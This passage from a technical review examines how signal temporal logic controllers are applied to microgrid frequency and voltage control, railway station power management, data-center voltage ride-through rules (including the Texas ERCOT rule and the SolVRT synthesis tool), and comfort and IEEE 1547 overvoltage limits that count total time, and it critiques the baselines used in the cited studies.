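A speed of 2 radians per second is about 0.32 Hz. Time zero is when the fault is cleared, and $T$ is 10 seconds.

This is already a fixed bound from two seconds onward. It contains only "and" and "always", so there is nothing for a binary variable to decide. (The formula is in metric temporal logic. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Frequency Regulation Utilising Electric Vehicles* (2020) uses linear temporal logic for a similar purpose, so a deadline there has to become a number of steps.)

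The difficulty lies in the physics. The generators' equations are nonlinear, and the loads add algebraic equations that must hold at every instant. Xu and colleagues therefore don't use a mixed-integer program. They first choose a feedback law that cancels the nonlinear terms, and then improve the remaining input by gradient descent:

1. Simulate the system with the current input and find the time and the limit at which the robustness is lowest.
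2. If the robustness is below 0.3, change the input in the direction that raises it fastest.
3. Otherwise, change the input in the direction that reduces the storage effort fastest.
4. Repeat until the effort stops falling, or for at most 100 rounds.

For these limits, a robustness of 0.3 means staying at least 0.3 inside each one, so a limit of ±2 radians per second becomes ±1.7. An engineer could write these tighter limits by hand. The search finds a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

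In the resulting plan, the storage units absorb a lot of power in the first one or two seconds, while the generators run too fast. The storage units then feed power back to keep the frequency from dropping too far, and their contribution fades after five seconds. The longer the fault lasts, the more storage power the plan needs. The optimization penalizes that power but doesn't limit it, as a real battery would.

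The margin of 0.3 allows for uncertainty about how long the fault will last, which may be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.2 seconds. The generators speed up until the fault is cleared. Xu and colleagues define a distance between two trajectories that can't grow while the controller is running, so a trajectory that starts close to the simulated one stays close to it. One simulation, with the fault cleared after 0.195 seconds, was enough to prove that the system satisfies the formula for every clearing time in this range, as long as the equations are correct.

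This is a stronger result than a single successful simulation, and it is close to what guaranteed-safe AI asks for. It comes from the distance argument, though, and would work just as well with handwritten limits. The uncertainty concerns the state of the generators when the fault is cleared. It doesn't affect the deadline, which always counts from that moment. (Xu and colleagues later treated random wind power as well, with a probabilistic guarantee.)

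The study mainly compares a precomputed input, which can't respond to unexpected disturbances, with a feedback law. Xu and colleagues derived the feedback law from the simulation by sorting 1,001 data points into 94 groups and fitting a linear rule to each. They then simulated 20 runs with a disturbance equivalent to the first storage unit drawing about 43 MW more for 0.2 seconds. The precomputed input let the first generator's speed fall below the limit of −2 radians per second, while the feedback law kept it above. Both controllers used the same formula, and Xu and colleagues did not test an ordinary optimal controller with the same bounds.

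They also argue that a timed formula would be useful in electricity markets that pay storage operators according to how fast and accurately they respond, because it measures that performance precisely. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* describes STL as a step toward contracts between the components of a grid. Like checking a building's records, these uses don't require an STL controller.

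### Restoring voltage

Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Argonne National Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory applied the same approach to voltage. They began with *Secondary Voltage Control Via Demand-Side Energy Storage with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), where a very large grid fed the load. In 2020 they replaced this grid with a single generator.

Taousser and colleagues model a generator, a power line and a load with a storage unit next to it. When the load suddenly grows, the voltage there drops. The storage unit can raise it by injecting reactive power, which flows back and forth in an AC grid without delivering net energy. The MPC controller estimates the size of the disturbance from the measured voltage and plans four seconds ahead. It minimizes the total input subject to

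$$\mathbf{G}\big((|\Delta V| > 0.01) \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}(|\Delta V| \le 0.01)\big)$$

where $\Delta V$ is the voltage deviation as a fraction of the normal voltage. BluSTL turns this into a mixed-integer linear program.

Apart from its numbers, the rule is the same as the one for frequency in the diesel and wind microgrid. If the voltage leaves the 1% band as soon as the load changes, the rule is equivalent to

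$$-0.01 \le \Delta V_k \le 0.01 \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ from 2 seconds onward}$$

The model is linear and the storage input is continuous, so this version would be a linear program. All the binary variables come from the formula, and none is needed once the controller has detected the disturbance. If the disturbance comes at an unknown time, the controller only has to record when the voltage first left the band and set the deadline two seconds later. Without that record, each replanning step would postpone the deadline, as happened with the room that never warmed.

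(The formula has a misplaced bracket where the paper gives it with numbers. The first "always" covers only the "if" part:

$$\mathbf{G}(|\Delta V| > 0.01) \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}(|\Delta V| \le 0.01)$$

Taken literally, this condition applies only if the voltage is outside the band at all times, so a single moment inside the band satisfies it. It is presumably a misprint, because the general version in the same paper is correct. But a program would accept either one.)

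Taousser and colleagues also tried the rule without the inner "always", which lets the voltage leave the band repeatedly, for less than two seconds each time. This version does leave a choice even when the fault time is known. It could save some reactive power, but only by letting the voltage be outside the band more often.

In the simulations, the voltage met both versions of the rule. A controller without the formula took more than five seconds to restore it. A conference paper from the same year, *Voltage Restoration in Microgrids using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Taousser, Olama and colleagues, 2020), reports a much larger gap for an islanded microgrid, meaning one that is cut off from the main grid. There the voltage had to return to within 2% in five seconds. The comparisons look less impressive next to the limits on the storage input:

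| Requirement | Formula used? | Largest input allowed | Limit on rate of change | Recovery time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 1% in 2 s | Yes | 0.4 | No | Under 2 s |
| Within 1% in 2 s | No | 0.2 | No | Over 5 s |
| Within 2% in 5 s | Yes | 7 or 10 | No | Under 5 s |
| Within 2% in 5 s | No | 4.5 | Yes | Over 42 s |
| Within 2% in 5 s | No | 6 | Yes | Over 60 s, to zero deviation |

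In every comparison, the controller with the temporal logic formula was allowed a larger input. This alone can have a large effect. In the islanded microgrid, the storage unit's output approaches its final value with a time constant of about 2.4 seconds, so after 2.5 seconds a unit with an input limit of 7 can deliver as much reactive power as a unit with a limit of 4.5 can ever deliver. The baseline in that comparison also had to change its input gradually.

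The objectives differ too. The baseline minimizes the sum of the input and the voltage deviation, with equal weights. In the islanded case, the input reaches several units while the deviation stays below 0.2, so the objective provides little incentive for a fast recovery. The baseline also has no voltage constraint.

Taousser and colleagues conclude that control without temporal logic may or may not meet the deadline, and depends on trial and error. This is true of a controller that only penalizes the deviation, but not of one with a fixed bound on the deviation from the deadline onward, which is a standard constraint in MPC. With the same input limits and objective, a baseline with this bound should perform almost identically to the temporal logic controller.

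Both studies also appear to simulate the same linear model that the controller uses for its predictions. These controllers would be worth testing on a more detailed model, since a schedule for the diesel and wind microgrid failed because of an error of about a hundredth of a hertz.

### A test on 24-volt hardware

In February 2020, the Oak Ridge group tested the frequency controller on hardware, not just in simulation (Ferrari Maglia, Olama and Ollis, 2020, *Hardware-in-the-loop Testing of Signal Temporal Logic Frequency Control in a Microgrid*). The test platform runs at only 24 volts and reproduces a microgrid with a diesel generator and two wind turbines of the same type that Zhang and colleagues simulated. The measured frequency closely matched the simulated frequency and satisfied the STL specification.

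This is better evidence than a simulation, because a controller on real hardware has to cope with delays and imperfect measurements. In the microgrid of Zhang and colleagues, even a short delay in detecting the disturbance or switching on the turbines could use up much of the safety margin. The frequency initially falls by 1.05 Hz per second, so it covers the whole margin of 0.015 Hz in about 14 milliseconds, which is less than one step of the controller.

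Still, the agreement between hardware and simulation mainly supports the frequency model and the turbines' support mode, because a schedule computed with a handwritten bound would have sent the same kind of on/off signals to the same equipment. A 24-volt platform also leaves out many problems that could occur at full scale, such as mechanical stress on a turbine as it slows down and speeds up again, or relay settings left unchecked for years.

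Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Provision for Guaranteed Frequency/Voltage Range and Time Requirements in Microgrids* lists the temporal-logic controllers as an invention and gives a contact for companies that want a license. Two members of the group then moved on to a different kind of controller. *Design and Evaluation of a Model-Free Frequency Control Strategy in Islanded Microgrids* (Ferrari Maglia, Park and Olama, 2021) tests it with power hardware in the loop, meaning that real power flows between the equipment and the simulator. As the title indicates, this controller doesn't rely on a model of the microgrid, and modeling errors had spoiled the earlier schedule.

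### Power management at a railway station

Frequency and voltage control acts over seconds. Power management means choosing, over minutes and hours, when to charge a battery, when to buy electricity and what to do with a surplus. A railway station is an interesting case because a braking train can use its motors as generators and send short bursts of power back to the station.

In *Power management via STL specifications of a DC microgrid integrating renewables and storage devices*, Takayama, Saoud and Iovine (2024) design a controller for a station that combines this braking energy with renewable generation, several kinds of storage and a connection to the main grid. They use STL to define how these parts should work together, put the formulas into MPC, and solve the resulting mixed-integer program in numerical simulations.

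Storage can require binary variables even without an STL formula. Suppose a battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging. If it charges at 100 kW and discharges at 81 kW simultaneously, its stored energy doesn't change and 19 kW is lost. No real battery can do this, but an optimizer could schedule it to get rid of excess braking energy. A binary variable that allows either charging or discharging, but not both, prevents this.

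Temporal logic has more to offer here than after a fault, because the controller's own decisions can start the clock. Take a hypothetical rule that a battery below 30% must be back at 50% within half an hour:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((S < 30) \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,30\text{ min}]}(S \ge 50)\big)$$

The timetable tells the controller roughly when trains will brake. It doesn't tell when the charge $S$ will fall below 30%, since that depends on when the controller chooses to discharge. So there is no fixed time from which an engineer could impose a bound, short of forbidding the battery to go below 30% at all. With five-minute steps, she would have to write something like

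$$S_k \ge 30 - 30\,a_k, \qquad S_k \ge 50\,b_k, \qquad a_k \le b_k + b_{k+1} + \dots + b_{k+6}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are binary variables. If the charge is below 30% at step $k$, then $a_k$ must be 1, so at least one of the seven $b$ variables must also be 1, and the charge at that step must be at least 50%. Three lines are manageable, but a dozen such rules for several storage devices would be a good case for the automatic translation.

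The drawback of the mixed-integer program is its computing time. A second microgrid study, *Iterative Optimization-based Control of a Class of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems* (2024) by Takayama and colleagues, replaced it with an iterative method that was significantly faster for longer horizons. The method also addressed the mixed-integer controller's sometimes volatile and discontinuous behavior. In a station, sudden jumps could mean switching a battery back and forth for a tiny gain.

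Conventional optimization already handles most of the same elements. *Integrating Optimal EV Charging in the Energy Management of Electric Railway Stations* (Pierrou and Hug, 2023) simulates the station at Chur, Switzerland, with storage, braking energy, renewable generation and electric car chargers. The controller replans repeatedly to keep the daily peak in car charging low. Across many scenarios, the whole system significantly reduced the station's average daily operating cost and stayed within the peak load limits.

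On a larger scale, *Distributed Intraday Energy Management for 16.7-Hz Railway Power Systems* (2026) plans for a whole railway power network in 15-minute steps, with power plants, storage along the tracks and a converter to the public grid. It treats the braking power that the network accepts as a decision of its own. The accepted power can't exceed what the trains make available, which takes one linear inequality per step:

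$$0 \le P^{\text{accepted}}_k \le P^{\text{available}}_k$$

The network can reject surplus braking energy, and the problem remains convex. To handle uncertainty, the controller plans for several scenarios at once. None of this requires a deadline. An STL formula would become relevant if the operator added rules like the one for the low battery. An obvious test would be to add such rules to one of these controllers, first as hand-written constraints and then in STL, and compare the cost, the solving time and the number of mistakes.

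## Voltage ride-through rules for data centers

A data center protects its computers by disconnecting from the grid when the voltage drops. Batteries in its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) take over at once, and diesel generators follow if the problem lasts. If many data centers disconnect at the same time, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and its voltage and frequency rise. Grid operators have therefore started to write voltage ride-through rules, which specify how long large loads must stay connected during a disturbance and how quickly they must return to normal consumption. These rules contain thresholds and deadlines in seconds, so they seem well suited to STL.

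### Two incidents in Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. *Incident Review*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes what followed. Switches at both ends of the line automatically tried to reconnect it and hit the same fault each time, causing six voltage sags in 82 seconds. Each sag lasted at most 66 milliseconds but lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers that had switched themselves to backup power.

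About 1,260 MW of this load disconnected at the third voltage sag and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to a control scheme that counts sags and switches the site to backup power, typically after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it manually.

A larger incident followed on July 22, 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after another line fault in the same region, the largest such transfer the grid operator PJM has experienced. The first disconnections raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused more data centers to disconnect.

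### The Texas rule

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the final text of its rule for large computing loads, which sets three main duties during a sag:

- Stay connected for a time that depends on the depth of the sag.
- Keep drawing power. Between 0.5 and 0.9 of normal voltage, consumption may fall only in proportion to the voltage. Below 0.5 it may fall as far as necessary.
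- Return to at least 90% of the earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage rising above 0.9.

| Voltage (fraction of normal) | Minimum time connected |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | no limit |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 s |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 s |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 s |
| below 0.35 | 0.15 s |

Suppose a site is drawing 200 MW when the voltage falls to 0.7 per unit for 0.4 seconds. The site must stay connected, keep drawing at least 140 MW, and return to 180 MW within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

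Sites that complete their connection agreements by January 1, 2028 have to meet the power requirement for voltages below 0.8 only if their equipment can. Later sites that can't meet it may transfer their load away from the grid during the voltage sag, but must then be back at 90% within half a second instead of two seconds.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the rule on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. It exempts many sites that were running or had signed their agreements by November 14, 2025. Cooper (2026), who heads a company that develops power infrastructure, writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first facilities built to the rule were about to come online in November 2026. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost of compliance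 at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, which would be $100 million to $200 million for a 200 MW site. ERCOT (2026) maintains that modern power systems can meet the thresholds.

National rules are further off. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that NERC's first standards for computing loads passed their final ballot in October and would apply to loads of 50 MW or more. NERC sent its proposals to the federal regulator in November, and *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) covers them alongside PJM's own. Wharton expected this first phase to leave out minimum ride-through times and a standard for those to follow in 2027.

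Denmark's rule was already in force in 2025. It has the same three parts, but lets consumption fall to zero during the sag and sets a slower recovery: 80% after 5 seconds, 90% after 20 and 95% after 30.

### The rule as three STL clauses

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan and New York University presented SolVRT, a program that turns such a rule into a controller or shows that none exists for a given model. Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers*, worked from the May 2026 draft of the Texas rule and wrote it as

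$$\varphi_{\text{conn}} = \mathbf{G}_{[t_f,\,t_r]}\,(v_i \ge v_{\text{trip}})$$
$$\varphi_{\text{floor}} = \mathbf{G}_{[t_f,\,t_r]}\,(p \ge \mu)$$
$$\varphi_{\text{rec}} = \mathbf{F}_{[t_r,\,t_r+2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,T_{\text{hold}}]}\,(p \ge 0.9\,p_{\text{pre}})$$

The voltage sag starts at $t_f$ and ends at $t_r$. The site draws power $p$ from the grid, and it was drawing $p_{\text{pre}}$ when the sag began. The floor $\mu$ is $v_g\,p_{\text{pre}}$, or zero if the grid voltage $v_g$ is below 0.5.

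The connection clause concerns $v_i$, the lowest voltage at the computing equipment inside the site. The Texas rule doesn't mention this voltage, but the formula includes it because the site's own protection disconnects the site when $v_i$ falls below $v_{\text{trip}}$, which is 0.9 in the experiments. The clause would be easier to satisfy at a site with more tolerant protection.

The rule allows infinitely many shapes of sag. Wang and colleagues replace them with a single worst-case trace, which at every moment takes the lowest voltage that the rule still requires a site to endure:

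$$v_g'(t) = \min\{v : \text{dur}(v) \ge t\}$$

Here $\text{dur}(v)$ is the time from the table. With the final Texas values, the voltage is zero for the first 0.15 seconds, then 0.35 until 0.25 seconds, 0.5 until 0.5 seconds and 0.8 until 2 seconds, after which it recovers.

This case is the hardest for the connection clause, but not necessarily for the power floor, which is higher in a shallow sag than in a deep one. A site that complies at 0.5 could in principle fail at 0.7, so it makes sense that the sizing study below also checks each depth separately.

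### From the clauses to a controller

The site's UPS units and batteries connect to the grid through power converters. The controller chooses how much active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$ they exchange with it. A linearized model of the site's wiring predicts the effect on the internal voltages:

$$v = Rp + Xq + v_0$$

In this equation $p$ and $q$ are the active and reactive power injected at each point, $v_0$ is the grid voltage, and the matrices $R$ and $X$ contain the resistances and reactances of the wiring. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage.

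Each converter also has a rating $S$, which $P$ and $Q$ share:

$$P^2 + Q^2 \le S^2$$

A 25 MVA converter that carries 20 MW has $\sqrt{25^2 - 20^2} = 15$ MVAr left to support the voltage. It can supply more reactive power only by carrying less active power, which may violate the floor.

SolVRT inserts the voltage trace, a record of the computing load, and the site's equations into the clauses, then searches for the smallest converter action that satisfies every clause. It uses a new version of BluSTL, the toolbox that Zhang and colleagues used for their microgrid.

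The connection and floor clauses need no binary variables because both are "always" formulas with linear predicates. The trace fixes $v_g$ in advance, so $\mu$ is a known number at each step. The converter limit needs no binary variables either, since the permitted values of $P$ and $Q$ form a disc, which is convex.

Only the recovery clause contains a choice, namely when the two-second deadline is met. With steps of 0.02 seconds there are 101 possible moments. As with the microgrid deadlines, a fixed bound avoids the choice:

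$$p(t) \ge 0.9\,p_{\text{pre}} \quad \text{for } t_r + 2 \le t \le t_r + 2 + T_{\text{hold}}$$

If $T_{\text{hold}}$ were one second, the STL clause would also accept a site that recovers after 0.5 seconds, holds until 1.5 seconds and then drops out again, which a grid operator would not want.

The rest of the problem depends little on time. The wiring equations use only present values, and the model doesn't track the batteries' charge, so the controller's actions at one moment don't affect what it can do at the next. The connection and floor clauses therefore amount to a separate small problem at each instant.

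### Tests on a simulated grid

The simulated site draws up to 200 MW. It has eight computing clusters of 20 MW each, a 40 MW cooling plant and two 20 MVA batteries. Wang and colleagues connected it to a model of a transmission grid with 140 buses (connection points) and simulated short circuits nearby. For these tests they gave each cluster a 40 MVA converter, which was large enough for a controller to be able to meet the ride-through rules at every depth of voltage dip they considered. The controller measured the voltage and replanned every 0.02 seconds.

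The main baseline is a penalty-based controller adapted from Xie, Cui and Wierman (2025), in *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through*. It minimizes

$$\|v_i - 1\|^2 + c\,\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$$

where $u$ is the converters' action, $u_{\text{nom}}$ is their normal operation and the weight $c$ determines how reluctant the controller is to act. It has the same converter limits as the synthesized controller but no constraint on voltage, power floor or recovery.

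| Controller | Grid voltage in the sag | Internal voltage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 | Trips after 0.02 s |
| Penalty, $c = 5$ | Same fault | 0.79 | Trips at the start |
| Penalty, $c = 0.8$ | Same fault | About 0.90 | Trips after 0.34 s |
| Penalty, $c = 0.001$ | Same fault | About 1 | Complies |
| Synthesized | 0.83, 0.70 and 0.54 | Just above 0.90 | Complies in all three |

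(The grid voltage varies a little between the runs on the same fault, because the site's reactive power also supports the grid.)

So a well-tuned conventional controller complied too. SolVRT's demonstrated advantage is that engineers can know in advance that the controller will comply, at least for the modeled site and sag. They can't tell from the penalty formula that a weight of 0.001 will work and 0.8 will not, so they would have to find a good weight by simulating many faults. The controller with $c = 0.8$ appeared to work for a third of a second before it tripped. The weight of 0.001 might also fail in a deeper sag than the one tested, because trying to hold the voltage near 1 could use up converter capacity needed to stay above the power floor.

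But as in the voltage-restoration studies, this advantage comes from hard constraints that the baseline lacks. Wang and colleagues did not test conventional MPC with $v_i \ge 0.9$, $p \ge \mu$ and the fixed recovery bound, which would also either find a compliant plan or report that the problem is infeasible.

The synthesized controller keeps the internal voltage only 0.005 above the trip level, which leaves little room for model error. The site's grid is simulated separately, which is a better test than using the controller's own model throughout. However, the controller passes only its total active and reactive power to that simulation, so the internal voltages apparently still come from the linear equations it plans with.

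The controller's speed also matters. Xie and colleagues tested their centralized controller on a smaller grid that lost a generator. The voltage deviated from its target by at most 0.061 when the controller was delayed by 50 milliseconds, and by as much as 0.117 when it was delayed by 200 milliseconds. The protection in the SolVRT simulation trips after 20 milliseconds, so with either delay the site would have disconnected before the controller could act.

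### When no controller complies

The facility on which the researchers based their model has 25 MVA converters instead of 40. With these, SolVRT reports that no compliant controller exists. Wang and colleagues then searched for the largest power floor that the site could sustain at each of 81 sag depths, assuming that the sag begins when the site is drawing its full 200 MW. The results fall into three ranges:

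- From 0.90 down to about 0.65, the site can comply.
- Between 0.65 and 0.62, it can stay connected or keep drawing enough power, but not both.
- Below 0.62, it can't hold its internal voltage at 0.9 even if it gives up the power floor.

At a voltage of 0.63 per unit, for example, staying connected takes 234 MVAr of reactive power. The site can then draw at most 92 MW, which is less than the required minimum of 0.63 × 200 = 126 MW.

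A rough calculation explains these figures. The internal voltage has to rise by 0.27, from 0.63 to 0.90, and in a linear model the reactive power needed is about proportional to this rise. Suppose the two batteries supply 40 MVAr and the eight converters, with a total rating of 200 MVA, supply the rest. The converters' remaining capacity can carry active power for the computers. The 40 MW for cooling doesn't pass through them.

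| Grid voltage | Reactive power needed | Power the site can draw | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 173 MVAr | 189 MW | 140 MW |
| 0.65 | 217 MVAr | 134 MW | 130 MW |
| 0.63 | 234 MVAr | 89 MW | 126 MW |
| 0.62 | 243 MVAr | more than the 240 MVAr available | 124 MW |

The arithmetic places both boundaries correctly. At 0.5, the deepest sag with a minimum power requirement, it gives a required rating of about 39 MVA per converter, close to the 38 MVA found by SolVRT's search. For a site modeled this simply, a spreadsheet would be enough to choose the converters. A search like SolVRT's would be more useful for a site with many different converters and cables.

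Raising the reactance of the site's connection by 49% also restored compliance in the model, because each unit of reactive power then changes the voltage more. Limiting the site to 32% of its rated power removed the conflict between 0.65 and 0.62 but did not help below 0.62. Even this result is probably optimistic, because the lower floor at 0.62 is just under 40 MW, which the cooling plant can meet alone only if it keeps running at full power while the computers use 24 MW instead of 160 MW.

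The finding that no controller complies applies only to the three clauses, and the final Texas rule is looser. Until 2028, a site is exempt from the power floor if its equipment can't hold it, which removes the conflict between 0.65 and 0.62. A site that transfers its load during the sag and takes it back within half a second may well comply below 0.62 too, without new converters. An owner who relied on the infeasibility result could spend a lot of money on equipment the rule doesn't require.

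Encoding the exception would also give the formula an "or" that matters: keep drawing power during the sag, or recover within half a second. One binary variable $y$ is enough for this, with $M$ again a large constant:

$$p \ge \mu - M y \ \text{ during the sag}, \qquad p \ge 0.9\,p_{\text{pre}} - M(1 - y) \ \text{ from 0.5 s after it}$$

### Finding the clauses that conflict

When a problem is infeasible, a good solver can return an irreducible infeasible subset, a group of constraints that can't all hold together but become feasible if any one is removed. This standard function also works on handwritten constraints. SolVRT applies the same idea to whole clauses. Three clauses give only seven combinations, so it solves the problem for each.

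Knowing which clauses conflict helps an engineer choose a remedy. If the connection and floor clauses conflict, using less power before the sag can help. If the connection clause cannot be met even on its own, the site needs different hardware. A solver's list of individual inequalities would be harder to read, especially after an automatic translation, when nobody has written those inequalities or given them meaningful names. Naming the clauses therefore partly solves a problem that the translation creates. An engineer who writes the constraints by hand can label them "connection", "floor" and "recovery" and run the same seven tests.

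The idea also dates back to 2016, when Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, traced a solver's infeasible subset of constraints back to the predicates of an STL formula and calculated small changes that would make the formula feasible. In one example, a car could not cross an intersection safely while accelerating at 1.5 m/s² or more, but could when the minimum was lowered to 0.68 m/s². A data center can't rewrite the grid code, so SolVRT looks for the smallest change to the site instead. This is probably more practical for someone who has to buy the converters.

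### What the wording left open

Writing the formula exposed two gaps in the Texas rule. One is that the rule doesn't define how to measure a site's consumption before the disturbance, which matters for AI training because power can swing widely within seconds. Wang and colleagues use the value at the instant the sag begins, which was 160 MW in their grid tests and 200 MW in the sizing study. That difference raises the floor by a quarter. An average over the previous minute would give a different value again.

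The rule also requires consumption to return to 90% within two seconds but doesn't explicitly require it to stay there, so a brief spike would satisfy the literal wording. The researchers added the holding time $T_{\text{hold}}$ to rule this out, but its length is their choice, not ERCOT's.

These findings are useful, and a regulator could fix both problems with one sentence. Writing the rule precisely in any form would have exposed the first problem, because an engineer who writes $p \ge 0.9\,p_{\text{pre}}$ by hand also needs a value for $p_{\text{pre}}$.

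The formula omits ERCOT's limit on current. During a sag, a site's current may reach at most 150% of its normal maximum, and only for half a second. In the deepest test, the site drew roughly 160 MW and supplied about 300 MVAr at 0.54 of normal voltage, which requires about three times its normal maximum current. The rule's wording doesn't make clear whether reactive current counts toward the limit, so this may be a third ambiguity.

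SolVRT's trace also contains only one sag, although repeated sags caused most of the loss in 2024. The Texas rule forbids a site to disconnect merely because it has counted several sags, if it must ride through each of them. If equipment limits make a counting scheme unavoidable, the site must withstand at least six sags in 90 seconds, which would be just enough to cover the Virginia sequence. The utility Dominion also expects data centers to tolerate several reconnection attempts, according to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026). A controller could therefore pass SolVRT's check at a site that would still disconnect after repeated sags because of its counting scheme.

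The Virginia sags were also deeper than any in the SolVRT tests, where voltage fell no lower than 0.54. Below 0.5, Wang and colleagues assume that the site briefly stops drawing power and then returns, with no converter action during the sag. They leave out high voltage because they consider it the easier case, but high voltage caused the additional disconnections in July 2026.

Ignoring the batteries' charge seems reasonable for one event, because carrying 160 MW of computing for two seconds takes about 90 kWh, spread over eight UPS units designed to run for tens of seconds. It is less certain that real UPS units would follow the controller's commands this quickly, since all the evidence so far comes from simulation.

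## Comfort and voltage rules that count total time

The Texas ride-through rule consists mostly of limits and deadlines, which STL can express directly. Many other rules for buildings and grids limit the total time that a temperature, voltage or frequency may spend out of range, however that time is spread, but STL has no operator that adds up time.

### Comfort standards

The European standard for indoor conditions, EN 16798-1, sets temperature ranges by category. For bedrooms in winter, REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, lists 21–25 °C for category I, 20–25 °C for category II and 18–25 °C for category III. The European Commission recommends category II, according to the industry association Eurovent (2025). A controller can represent each range as two inequalities per time step.

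But a building doesn't have to stay within its comfort range all the time. *Acceptable deviations*, guidance from the sustainable building certification scheme BREEAM, allows deviations in up to 6% of yearly occupied hours, based on the technical report that accompanies EN 16798-1. *Level(s) indicator 4.2* (Dodd, Donatello and Cordella, 2020), a European Commission manual, measures comfort as the percentage of time outside 18–27 °C during the heating and cooling seasons. Designers mostly calculate these figures by simulating a building before anyone moves in, so the controller isn't required to meet them later, though an owner could still reasonably want it to.

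In an office that people use for 2,600 hours a year, 6% is 156 hours. The office could be cold for an occasional hour or for three weeks in January. The recovery rule for the cold room prevents long cold spells but doesn't limit the total, so two out of every three readings could be too cold all year.

ASHRAE 55, the American comfort standard, also limits how fast the temperature may change, both in cycles and in slow drifts. (Hensen (1990), in *Literature Review on Thermal Comfort in Transient Conditions*, concluded that experiments supported the limits on cycles at the time, but perhaps not those on drifts.) Suppose, for illustration, that the temperature may change by at most 2 °C within an hour. In half-hour steps, an engineer would write

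$$-2 \le T_{k+1} - T_k \le 2, \qquad -2 \le T_{k+2} - T_k \le 2$$

This needs no binary variables. It is slightly awkward in STL because an STL predicate compares values at a single moment, so the engineer would first have to add the earlier temperatures to the model as separate signals.

### Overvoltage limits in IEEE 1547

The engineering association IEEE (2018) publishes a standard, IEEE 1547, for connecting solar panels, batteries and other small power sources to distribution grids. It contains plain limits, deadlines and totals:

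- The direct current that a source feeds into the grid must not exceed 0.5% of its rated output current.
- If part of the grid becomes cut off and the source is unintentionally keeping it live, the source must trip within 2 seconds.
- After riding through a voltage disturbance, a source must restore at least 80% of its earlier active current within 0.4 seconds.
- A source must be able to stay connected at frequencies from 57 to 58.8 Hz, as long as the total time below 58.8 Hz is less than 299 seconds in any ten minutes.
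- The total time that a source pushes the instantaneous voltage above certain levels must stay within limits in any one minute.

The last rule deals with a problem that Walling (2017), in *Revision of IEEE Standard 1547*, explains. If a feeder loses its connection to the substation while its solar panels are producing much more than its customers use, the inverters continue to push out the same current. The voltage can then approach twice its nominal value for a very short time. The previous version of the standard had no numerical limit for this. The current limits, as multiples of the normal peak voltage, are:

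| Instantaneous voltage | Total time allowed in any minute |
| --- | --- |
| above 2.0 | none |
| above 1.7 | 1.6 ms |
| above 1.4 | 3 ms |
| above 1.3 | 16 ms |

Ten spikes of 0.1 ms above 1.7 are acceptable, but twenty are not. A limit on the length of a single spike would not distinguish between these two cases.

### Cumulative-time STL

To express such rules, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add one operator to STL. The formula $\mathbf{C}^{\tau}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ holds at step $t$ if $\varphi$ is true at $\tau$ or more of the steps from $t+a$ to $t+b$:

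$$\sum_{t'=t+a}^{t+b} \mathbb{1}[\varphi \text{ is true at } t'] \ \ge\ \tau$$

With one reading per minute, "at least 20 °C for 57 of the next 60 readings" is written as $\mathbf{C}^{57}_{[0,59]}(T \ge 20)$. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives "eventually", and setting $\tau$ to the number of readings gives "always".

The robustness of the new operator is the $\tau$-th largest margin in the interval. The four temperature readings in the background section had margins of +0.5, −0.6, −0.2 and +1.2 °C. "At least two of four readings in range" therefore has robustness 0.5, and "at least three of four" has robustness −0.2.

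The operator sets a minimum, so a maximum has to be turned around. At most 1.6 ms above 1.7 means that the voltage is lower for the rest of the minute. With steps of 0.1 ms, Chen and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbf{C}^{600000-16}_{[0,600000]}\,(v < 1.7)$$

where $v$ is the absolute value of the voltage. (The interval from 0 to 600,000 contains 600,001 readings, so the formula actually allows 17 readings above the limit instead of 16.)

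They tested the logic on a simulated microgrid with two power sources, two transformers and a load. Short circuits caused the overvoltages, and a monitoring program checked the voltage against all four limits while the simulation ran. In one run with two short circuits, the program detected a violation after 0.072 seconds, so the rest of the minute didn't need to be simulated. Over 100 runs, stopping early reduced the simulation time by 45%.

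The program monitors the voltage but doesn't control anything. A simple counter would give the same yes-or-no answer by adding one when a reading exceeds the limit and subtracting one when that reading leaves the one-minute window. Unlike the counter, the program also computes the robustness, which measures how close the voltage came to breaking the rule.

Chen and colleagues' formula for this test uses windows of 60,000 steps, which is six seconds instead of a minute. This is probably a misprint, since their introductory example uses 600,000 steps. As printed, the formula would allow two 1 ms spikes half a minute apart, although together they exceed the 1.6 ms limit.

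### Can STL really not count?

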